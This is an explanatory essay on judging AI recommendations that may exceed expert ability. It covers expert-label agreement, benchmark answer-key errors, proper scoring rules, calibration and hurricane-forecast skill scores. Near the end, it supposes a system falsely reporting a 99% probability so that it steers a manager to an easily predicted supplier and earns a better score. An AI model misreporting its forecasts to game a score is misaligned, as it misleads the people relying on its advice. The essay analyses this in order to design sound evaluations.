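# How to judge AI recommendations that are better than the experts can judge

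## Why agreement with experts fails as a test

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give advice that people used to get from specialists, such as how to read a scan or whether a payment looks fraudulent. The usual way to test this advice has been to compare it with experts' judgments. For example, fraud analysts and the system label the same transactions, and the system scores a point for each label that matches. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, describes this as the normal practice until recently, but points out that it stops working on some tasks because the systems outperform the experts who provide the labels. Huyen compares this to a student marking the teacher's solution.

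Four terms recur from here on. A *recommendation* is advice to take one option over others, and it implies a prediction of what each option would bring. A surgeon who recommends an operation predicts that the patient will do better with it than without it. The *outcome* is what happened, such as whether the patient walked again or the borrower repaid, measured without asking whether any expert approves of the advice. A *reference standard* is whatever the grader treats as the right answer, which may be an expert's label, a laboratory result or a later event. A *baseline* is the simple or existing method the system has to beat, such as the market price, current expert practice or the base rate (how often the event happens anyway).

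Experts make a good baseline, but their judgments can't also serve as the reference standard. A hospital with a new scan-reading system wants to know, above all, whether the system is more accurate than the hospital's own radiologists. If the radiologists' readings are treated as the correct answers, the test can't show this, because every disagreement counts as an error by the system.

### A better system with a lower score

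Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. System A is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the expert's. System B copies the expert's answer on 95% of questions and gives the opposite answer on the other 5%, which are chosen at random.

System A agrees with the expert when both are right (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005), because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its agreement rate is therefore 86%. System B is right when it copies a correct expert (0.90 × 0.95) or disagrees with a mistaken one (0.10 × 0.05), so its accuracy is also 86%.

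| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Agrees with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 900 | 1,000 |
| System A | 950 | 860 |
| System B | 860 | 950 |

B scores nine points higher than A against the expert's labels, but its true accuracy is nine points lower. On the 140 questions where A and the expert differ, A is right 95 times and the expert 45 times. An evaluator who has only the expert's labels counts all 140 as A's mistakes, and a manager who always sided with the expert on these questions would reject the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

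If the expert's accuracy is $e$, the system's is $a$, and their errors are independent, they agree at a rate of $ea + (1-e)(1-a)$. When $a$ is 1, this rate equals $e$, so a flawless system would agree with this expert 90% of the time, five points less than B does. Any system that agrees with the expert more than 90% of the time must be repeating some of the expert's mistakes, whether or not their errors are independent.

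The formula also shows when expert labels rank systems correctly. If the systems' errors are all independent of the expert's and $e$ is above one half, agreement rises with accuracy. For example, systems that are right 70% and 80% of the time would agree with this expert on 66% and 74% of questions. The ranking can reverse only if a system shares the expert's errors, as B does. Such systems are common because developers often train systems on expert labels, which rewards them for reproducing the expert's mistakes as well as the correct answers.

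Independence is a strong assumption, because hard cases tend to be hard for everybody. If all 50 of A's errors fell among the expert's 100, A would agree with the expert on 950 questions, as many as B. An agreement rate by itself can therefore only set bounds on a system's accuracy.

Using more experts can help. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. A agrees with that majority 92.5% of the time, while B, which still copies one of the three, agrees with it 86.9% of the time, so the test correctly ranks A above B. But this works only if the experts' errors are independent, and three radiologists who trained in the same way will miss some of the same things.

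### Medical testing had the problem first

Regulators and statisticians faced this problem long before language models, whenever a new diagnostic test might be better than the accepted one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. If a manufacturer compares its test with anything less, the FDA wants it to report "percent agreement" instead of using the usual terms for accuracy, because agreement "is not a measure of 'correctness'". Two tests can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, the accepted test may be the one that is wrong.

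*Framework for the evaluation of new tests for tuberculosis infection* ranks studies of agreement as the lowest level of evidence about a diagnostic test. It recommends them only for a test that is cheaper or easier to use and that nobody expects to be more accurate, because a more accurate test may well agree poorly with the old one. This had already happened in cholera testing, where newer tests performed better than the gold standard and left researchers with nothing adequate to compare them with, according to *Review of Two Decades of Cholera Diagnostics*.

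Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, proposed getting round this problem by looking at the consequences of acting on each test, with the help of a "fair umpire". The umpire is a further test that need not be perfect, but it must distinguish diseased from healthy cases to some degree and must not be biased towards either of the tests being compared.

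In breast screening, later diagnoses provide a rough check on both the AI and the human readers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after a screening that found nothing. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* compared an AI system's risk scores with what later happened to women screened at ten Norwegian centres. Of the interval cancers, 38% had been in the top tenth of risk scores at the earlier screening. A much smaller study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, found that 17 of 46 interval cancers had received the highest possible score. If the original human reading were the reference standard, all of these high scores would count as false alarms. The later diagnoses show that they may have been early detections. This is uncertain because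 the Norwegian study did not check whether the system had marked the spot where the cancer appeared, and most of the women in the top tenth did not have cancer.

### Answer keys that are worse than the systems they grade

The same thing now happens to the tests that researchers use to rank AI models. Leading models scored poorly on physics benchmarks, yet physicists who used them at work found them strong. To find out why, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked faculty and graduate researchers to sort the apparent errors on six benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and examinations, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 apparent errors to a faulty question, answer key or grading program. One program gave zero to a model that wrote a rope's tension as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the same quantity written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

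Faulty grading programs and mistaken experts are separate problems. The stronger evidence about experts comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory written by specialists. The auditors repaired 29 of them and dropped one. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same evaluation procedure. Its gain on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, another collection of expert-written questions, is harder to interpret. The score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. For this benchmark and the three public-source ones, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing bad questions only from that group raises the score, and the auditors would have missed any wrong answer key that the model happened to match.

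*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately experts check claims. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had proposed themselves, in fields where each had published. Some of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, mostly sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error. The specialists knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. Working unassisted, they labelled 60.8% of these claims correctly. A system that checked claims well would score poorly if it were judged by its agreement with such labels.

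Faulty labels can also hide harm. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes non-experts who labelled medical images with an AI assistant. On two images that radiologists later confirmed as positive, both the assistant and the original labels said negative, so anyone who followed the assistant's wrong answer was marked correct. The assistant's apparent benefit depended strongly on which set of labels the researchers used.

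These problems will probably grow. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites two analyses from the same year for the argument that hard answer keys become too expensive, or impossible, to produce once models surpass the people who write them.

### When experts disagree with each other

In some fields, experts disagree too much to provide a single answer against which to test an AI's recommendation. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. They rated each reply for eight qualities on five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged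 from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

The psychiatrists differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least over attention-deficit disorder. Their disagreement came at least partly from different standards rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for respecting the limits of what an AI should do, and explained in an interview that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that the system was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply made no claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, so averaging their marks produces a standard that neither of them holds.

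Three raters are too few to show how common such splits are, but one clear case is enough to show that "agreement with experts" can't be treated as a single number. Measuring agreement also makes weak systems look better than they are. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which two doctors disagree about whether a disease is present. A coin flip will always match one of them, so it scores about as well as a doctor does.

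### The case for expert judgement

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) disagree that experts are losing their place. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, they call expert judgement irreplaceable. The paper comes from Forum AI, which builds evaluations from expert judgement and so has a stake in the answer, but their argument is serious. They rely on a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who held that expert intuition is valid under two conditions: the field has regularities that a person can learn, and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Goldfarb and colleagues think that medical diagnosis, legal reasoning and financial risk may all meet these conditions. They add that developers cannot credibly evaluate their own work, and that regulators seldom know the field well enough to do it for them.

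Other evidence supports the experts. In the DeepFact experiment, the specialists did far better when their job was to judge disputes. When an AI checker disagreed with the current label, it had to submit its evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. Physicists also found the errors in the physics benchmarks. And experts have local knowledge that a general system lacks. In *Editing with AI* (2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by correcting AI drafts. They found the drafts generally accurate and complete, with occasional factual errors, and a central part of their editing was fitting the answers to local practice and their patients' expectations.

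This is a good argument for keeping experts in the process, but a weaker one for using their approval as the measure. The feedback that Kahneman and Klein require consists of outcomes, so when experts have had plenty of it, an evaluator can often collect the same outcomes and score both the machine and the experts against them. If the experts have had little feedback, Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no special reason to trust them. This reasoning doesn't cover questions about what should count as good, such as how blunt a reply to a suicidal person should be, but the psychiatrists show that experts may give several answers to those.

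Goldfarb and colleagues' own experiment has the same limitation. They used expert guidance to build an automated judge of news sources, and its rankings were close to the experts' (a rank correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.59 and 0.27 for two AI agents that devised their own criteria). But the experiment scored judges by their agreement with expert consensus, so a judge better than the experts could not have come out ahead. They concede that consensus is not the same as objective truth.

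In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well clinicians and simple formulas predicted actual outcomes. Goldfarb and colleagues summarise his work and later reviews as showing that mechanical rules often outperform unstructured clinical judgement, and they reasonably take this as a reason to turn expertise into explicit procedures. If Meehl had instead scored the formulas by their agreement with the clinicians, no formula could have outperformed them.

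### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls it direct calibration when scientists use their own opinions on a subject to judge a colleague. Grading a machine by whether it agrees with an expert is direct calibration, and it makes sense only while the expert's opinions are more reliable than the machine's. After that, the expert is closer to a layperson who must choose between two doctors. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) named this the novice/expert problem in *Experts* and listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

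Arguments help novices less than one would hope, because novices cannot check most of the premises. Goldman allows that a novice may notice when one side answers every objection and the other never does, but he warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. Language models are very polished, so they can give that impression too.

Agreement from others depends on how they came to agree. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts' each believing a hypothesis $H$. The weight of their joint opinion is a ratio, namely how probable it is that both would believe $H$ if $H$ were true, divided by how probable that is if $H$ were false:

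$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction measures what the second expert adds. If $Y$ is a guru's disciple who believes whatever $X$ believes, the fraction is 1, and even a thousand such disciples add nothing. Goldman shows that the same is true of a disciple who sometimes disagrees, as long as $Y$ follows $X$ just as often when $X$ is wrong as when $X$ is right. System B copies the expert 95% of the time in both cases, so its agreement adds no evidence for the expert's answer. Yet it ranks first when systems are scored against expert labels.

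Credentials have the same weakness because, on Goldman's account, they ultimately depend on agreement with the people who award them. Evidence of bias is easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the nonprofit-sponsored reports had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to discount a vendor's evaluation of its own product, but it doesn't show whether the product's advice is right.

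Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. He gives the example of a prediction that an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but anyone there can check it on the day. Someone whose predictions of this kind keep turning out right must have some knowledge or method that the novice lacks, and the novice can establish this without acquiring any of it. Luck is an unlikely explanation if there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands. Track records are the only evidence on the list that remains just as useful for judging a system that surpasses every available expert, because the grader needs to know only what happened. Goldman admits that the record is often unavailable. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right.

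In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), Levy replied that using these criteria well itself takes expertise. To know whether a consensus is suspiciously uniform, for example, you have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. Judging track records takes expertise too. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work, you know that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In larger disputes, experts also disagree about how to measure success, as economists and epidemiologists did with lockdowns. Levy concludes that people mostly use such criteria to extend trust they already have, and that the better remedy is to improve the institutions that signal whom to trust.

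The brake pad example is a serious objection to careless use of track records. A recommendation to replace the pads implies a prediction about what would happen if they weren't replaced, and the outcome alone doesn't test that prediction. Levy's wider pessimism applies less to someone testing an AI system. He has in mind citizens facing public disputes that have lasted for years, in which each side attacks the other's evidence. An organisation deciding whether to rely on an AI system can choose the measure of success before the first recommendation arrives and keep the full record itself. It still needs some expertise to choose that measure sensibly, and outcome checks can be as badly made as answer keys. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* cites an audit that found flaws in the outcome checks of seven out of ten benchmarks for AI agents. But deciding what would count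 as success takes much less expertise than knowing in advance which advice will achieve it.

### Four situations

How far a track record can replace expert approval depends on when the outcome appears, and whether it appears at all.

| When the outcome appears | Example | Kind of test it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | Next week's sales | Record each recommendation in advance, then score it against the outcome and against a baseline |
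| Late | A cancer found years after a clear scan | Test the system on past cases, giving it only what was known at the time, and score live advice as results come in |
| Only if someone follows the advice | Repayment of a loan, where the bank lends only to applicants the system approves | Assign some decisions at random, or estimate what the other choice would have brought |
| Never | Whether another reply would have helped an anonymous caller more | Check the work behind the advice, and whether the system's answers are consistent with one another |

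## Recording and scoring a recommendation

Nobody can score advice that is too vague to be wrong. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI system about an order for 10,000 valves, and the system replies that supplier A looks a little shaky and supplier B may be worth considering. If A delivers late, the reply will look shrewd. If A delivers on time, the reply only mentioned a possibility. To get advice that an outcome can count against, the manager has to ask for more detail and write down the answer before placing the order:

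| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and system | 3 February; exact model version, with the question and documents it received |
| Option advised | Order from supplier B |
| Option rejected | Order from supplier A |
| Outcome to measure | Whether any of the order arrives after 31 March, according to the warehouse log |
| Probability of that outcome | 8% with B, 30% with A |
| Costs | B charges £6,000 more; a late order costs £40,000 |
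| What the manager would have done | Stayed with A |
| What the company did | To fill in later |

The entry needs a probability for each option because the advice depends on the difference between them. The manager should also enter their own choice, which is the baseline, before seeing the advice. The entry should include the model's version because developers often update their models, and a good track record for one version may not hold for the next.

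Naming the source that will settle the outcome also helps, because outcome records contain mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% for forecasting questions that an AI search tool settled.

The company should log every recommendation, including those it ignores. A log of only the followed advice would contain mostly advice the manager already found plausible and leave out many of the disagreements, which are the cases that show whether the system's judgement is better than the manager's. The company can still score advice it ignored. If it stays with A, for example, it can use the actual delivery date to score the 30% estimate.

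Weather forecasters have the most mature version of this practice. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each tropical storm's position and maximum wind at eight times over the next five days. According to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), when the NHC issues a special advisory between scheduled ones, it still grades the original forecast, so a late correction can't improve its record.

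### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule assigns a score to the stated probability $q$. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *Brier score* is $(q-y)^2$, usually averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is $\ln q$ if the event happened and $\ln(1-q)$ if it didn't. It is never above zero, and higher is better. If the company uses supplier A and the order is late, the system's 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 and a logarithmic score of −1.20. If the order is on time, the scores are 0.09 and −0.36.

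Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. To see why, let $p$ be the true probability. The forecaster gets a Brier score of $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when $q = p$. The expected logarithmic score is $p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope, $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is positive when $q < p$ and negative when $q > p$, so the score peaks at $q = p$.

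An AI system may have no stake in its score, but developers use scores to train systems and choose between versions. If the scoring rule isn't proper, they may select a version that exaggerates. A badly designed payment can also encourage exaggeration, even when the score is proper. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a forecaster whose bonus depends on passing a threshold or finishing first can gain by gambling on extreme probabilities. The bonus has to rise in proportion to the score to preserve honesty.

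The two scores differ most over rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and a system puts it at 0.1%. This worsens the expected Brier score by 0.00008, as much as giving a fair coin a 49.1% chance of heads. It worsens the expected logarithmic score by 0.014, nearly ninety times as much as the coin forecast does. The logarithmic score is therefore better at detecting a system that underestimates the risk of disasters. But a single forecast of 0% for something that happens produces a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and a clerical error can have the same effect. If 2% of recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster who is certain of an event does best by stating 98%.

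For a set of $n$ forecasts, Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the expected total of the squared errors:

$$E[S] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + n\sigma^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2.$$

The sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ comes from chance. It is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, and even someone who knew every true probability could not avoid it. The other term, $n\sigma^2$, comes from the forecaster's own error, where $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared difference between the stated and true probabilities.

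Chance usually contributes much more to a score than the forecaster's error does. Aldous considers 100 questions whose true probabilities run from 5% to 95%. A perfect forecaster would have an expected total score of 16.75, and a forecaster who was off by ten percentage points on every question would have an expected total only 1 point higher. The actual totals also vary with which events happen, so it takes many forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart.

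### Calibration and discrimination

The true probabilities are unknown in practice, but an evaluator can still find out what kind of mistakes a system makes. A system is *calibrated* if events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other values. It *discriminates* if it gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into these parts. Put forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts with stated probability $q_k$, and the event happened in a share $\bar{y}_k$ of them. If the event happened in a share $\bar{y}$ of all $n$ cases, then

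$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{discrimination}}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall base rate, and no forecaster can change it. Suppose the valve company collects ten forecasts of whether an order would be late:

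| Stated probability | Orders | Late | Share late | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

The squared errors add up to 2.20, so the average Brier score is 0.22. Four of the ten orders were late, which makes the uncertainty 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The 20% forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the 80% forecasts, which were half of the total, were 20 points too high, so miscalibration is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Each group's share of late orders was 20 points from the overall 40%, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Combining the three parts gives the same average score, 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22.

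If the pattern held over many more orders, the manager could read every 80% as 60%, which would remove the miscalibration and lower the score to 0.20. Adjusting the numbers this way can't improve discrimination, which requires better information about which orders will be late.

In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) caution that evaluators usually have to round the forecasts to form groups, and that small samples give biased estimates of the score's parts. The method also assumes that all the questions concern one kind of event, because a single base rate for late deliveries, elections and wars wouldn't mean anything.

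### Where scores mislead

Judging forecasters by calibration alone can make a useful one look worse than a useless one. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners are elected instead of 10%, and none of the others are. But the Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly. The informed forecaster scores about 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the other, because the gain in discrimination (0.0019) outweighs the miscalibration (0.0005).

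Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, has a different fault. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99% all have an expected accuracy of 70%, so an honest forecaster scores no better than one who exaggerates. The problem is worse with rare events. If a flood comes in 5% of weeks, a system that always gives it a probability of zero is 95% accurate but never warns anyone.

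Averaging can also hide a system's strengths. Paleka and colleagues take 50 questions about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. Forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.25 on the first set and 0.0475 on the second, where lower is better. A system that predicts the rare events perfectly but forecasts the base rate on the first set averages 0.125. A system that forecasts the base rate for the rare events but improves to 0.15 on the first set gets a better average, about 0.10. If the rare events are bank failures, a bank would probably still prefer the system that predicts them perfectly.

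The simplest remedy is to report scores separately for each kind of question. Paleka and colleagues also recommend publishing at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration, because each has its own faults.

### Skill against a baseline

A Brier score of 0.22 means little until the reader knows what an easy method would have scored. The *skill score* is the percentage by which a system's error is smaller than the baseline's:

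$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_{\text{baseline}} - e_{\text{system}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Zero means no improvement, and a negative score means the baseline was better. Someone who gave each of the ten valve orders a 40% chance of being late would have scored 0.24, so the system's skill is about 8%. This comparison is a little unfair to the system, because nobody knew the 40% until the orders had arrived. The company should fix the baseline in advance, for example at the previous year's rate. MacKay warns that a skill score can stop being proper when its baseline comes from the same events being scored. He also argues that rescaling can't make scores from different sets of questions fully comparable.

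For storm tracks, the NHC's baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the habits of past storms and the current storm's motion but has no information about the state of the atmosphere. It uses a similar model for wind speed. In 2025 the NHC began using AI models in live forecasting, including one from Google DeepMind that learned from past weather and past storms. According to the National Weather Service, the NHC's parent agency, the NHC and its partners tested these tools thoroughly before forecasters used any of them for operational decisions. Cangialosi and colleagues give the average errors for that season, from which the skill scores in brackets follow:

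| Forecast | Baseline | NHC's official forecast | DeepMind's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 2 days ahead (nautical miles) | 191.0 | 49.2 (74%) | 41.4 (78%) |
| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead (nautical miles) | 428.8 | 168.5 (61%) | 173.1 (60%) |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead (nautical miles) | 403.7 | 111.9 (72%) | 87.3 (78%) |
| Atlantic wind speed, 2 days ahead (knots) | 22.9 | 13.1 (43%) | 12.3 (46%) |
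| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 2 days ahead (knots) | 16.8 | 10.3 (39%) | 11.5 (32%) |

The model did better than the official forecast on some measures and worse on others, so which is better depends on the measure. The forecasters could also consult the model, so their forecast doesn't show how well people do unaided. The official forecast is still the right baseline for deciding whether to replace the current practice, which now includes the AI.

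Each row compares forecasts for the same storms at the same times. DeepMind's model was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms of the season. The official two-day track error was 53.4 nautical miles over all the storms, but 49.2 on the cases that both forecast. The model's error was 41.4, so comparing it with 53.4 would have exaggerated the model's lead by about half.

Skill scores also account for how hard a season was to predict. Atlantic storms were unusually hard to predict in 2025, so the baseline's two-day wind errors were 40% larger than the average for the previous five years. Errors in the official forecasts grew by 37%, so skill rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. A system can also appear more skilful because the baseline did worse. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested AI forecasts of when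 India's monsoon rains would begin. The models appeared more skilful when the researchers added 1965–1978 to the test, mainly because the baseline, the historical average date, did worse over the longer period.

The choice of baseline also affects headline results. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) credits the model with an extra day of warning. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) explains this as three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The NHC's 2025 figures for Atlantic tracks support this against one strong competitor, the main European physics-based model. DeepMind's three-day error was 66.5 nautical miles, and the European model's two-day error was 65.2. But against the official forecast, the gain was closer to half a day, since DeepMind's 60-hour error (50.8)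 was about the same as the official 48-hour error (49.2).

A system can do well on one quantity and badly on a seemingly closely related one. In 2025, the European centre's own AI model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its skill on wind speed was essentially negative, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). A system can also make good best guesses but give poor probabilities. One model that Masiwal and colleagues tested beat the historical average when it had to name a date up to 15 days ahead, but its probabilities over the same period scored worse than the historical frequencies. That result covers only three monsoon seasons, so it may be a fluke.

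A model with a low average error can still be wrong in a consistent and dangerous direction. *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (中村, 2026) describes a University at Albany test of DeepMind's cyclone forecasts from June 2022 to May 2026. The model's average wind errors one to five days ahead were smaller than those of the US government's hurricane model. But it tended to predict winds that were too weak, especially at longer range, and it underestimated the increase when storms strengthened rapidly. Actual winds also fell outside its stated ranges more often than they should have. Forecasters who know about the bias can allow for it, though the test used an older version of the model and the bias may or may not remain.

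The forecasters rely on this record because they have no explanation for the model's forecasts. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that he doesn't know why the model gets the right answer and that this makes him a little uncomfortable. The NHC uses it anyway, and in 2025, when Hurricane Melissa's winds were only 80 miles an hour, it predicted largely because of DeepMind's projections that the storm would reach Category 5, the highest. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that forecasters followed the model closely again for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, mainly because of its past performance. Conventional models initially predicted that Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted that it would hit the Florida Panhandle.

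The season-long averages are much better evidence than these two striking successes, because journalists had reason to write about these storms. Results so far from the following season support the averages. Lowry (2026) reported in September, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, that DeepMind's model was again ahead of the official track forecasts.

### From accurate forecasts to good decisions

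Average error counts mistakes of the same size equally, but they are rarely equally bad for someone who has to act. For example, a fruit grower can light heaters on a cold night for £1,000, or leave them off and lose £10,000 of fruit if there is a frost. Over a season, system C makes 22 mistakes (2 missed frosts and 20 false alarms), while system D makes 12 (10 missed frosts and 2 false alarms).

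The proper way to compare C and D is to add up each mistake's *loss against the best option*, which is how much worse off the grower is than with the best choice available. A missed frost costs £10,000 when heating would have cost £1,000, so the loss is £9,000. A false alarm wastes £1,000. C's mistakes therefore cost £38,000 and D's cost £92,000, although D is right more often. This measure also works with more than two options. If three treatments are worth 100, 98 and 20 to a patient, recommending the second-best loses 2 and recommending the worst loses 80, but a count of correct choices would treat the two mistakes the same.

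The costs also determine the probability of frost above which the grower should light the heaters. Heating is worthwhile when the probability times £10,000 is more than £1,000, so the threshold is 10%. Suppose the true chance of frost is 12% and the system puts it at 8%. The grower leaves the heaters off and faces an expected loss of £1,200 instead of paying £1,000, so the error costs £200 on average. If the true chance is 60% and the system puts it at 40%, the grower lights the heaters either way and the error costs nothing. But this second error adds 25 times as much to the expected Brier score as the first.

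The two ways of scoring are closely related. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the result of taking the best action for the stated probability. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) notes that when there are only two actions, this produces a threshold, and all probabilities on the same side of it earn the same score. Accuracy is a rule of this kind with the threshold at 50%, so it suits a decision only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is rarely true of real decisions.

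Different users have different thresholds. A neighbour with hardier fruit, who would lose only £2,000 in a frost, should light the heaters only when the chance of frost is above 50%. On a night with a 30% chance, a single recommendation for the whole valley will be wrong for one of the two growers. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making (2026)* makes the same argument about Indian farmers, who know things about their land and supplies that a forecaster doesn't.

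Masiwal and colleagues designed their monsoon test around the same concern. They counted missed onsets and false alarms as well as measuring the average error in days, because a farmer who plants much too early may lose the crop, and one without savings may want to avoid that above all. Up to 15 days ahead, most of the models had smaller average errors and fewer misses than the historical average, but about as many false alarms. The models' probabilities were generally too high, which is a serious problem for a farmer who acts only when rain is very likely. The results helped India's agriculture ministry choose two AI models for a forecasting programme in 2025. The programme corrected and blended the models' probabilities and sent them to about 38 million farmers by text message.

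Weather is well suited to this kind of scoring because lighting the heaters doesn't affect whether a frost comes. The grower can therefore work out what each option would have cost, even on nights when they ignored the advice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a general score of this type, which uses an external outcome to value the recommended action, whether or not anyone takes that action.

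The valve order is harder to score because a company that orders from B never finds out whether A would have been late. On the system's figures, the expected cost is 0.30 × £40,000 = £12,000 for supplier A and 0.08 × £40,000 + £6,000 = £9,200 for B, so B is £2,800 cheaper. If A's true chance of being late was only 20%, A's expected cost was £8,000, and the system recommended the supplier whose expected cost was £1,200 higher.

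This gap also undermines proper scoring. Suppose supplier A is late 40% of the time and supplier B is late 95% of the time. The manager always picks the supplier with the lower stated probability of being late, and scores only the forecast for that supplier. If the system reports both probabilities honestly, the manager picks A and the expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the system falsely reports 99% for A, the manager picks B and the expected score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The false report earns a much better (lower) score because it steers the company to a supplier that is almost certain to be late, which is an easy outcome to predict.

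*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives this as the reason ordinary proper scores fail when only the chosen option produces an outcome. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that an adviser with a stake in the choice has a further motive to distort the forecast. A software vendor that earns commission from supplier B would have such a motive.

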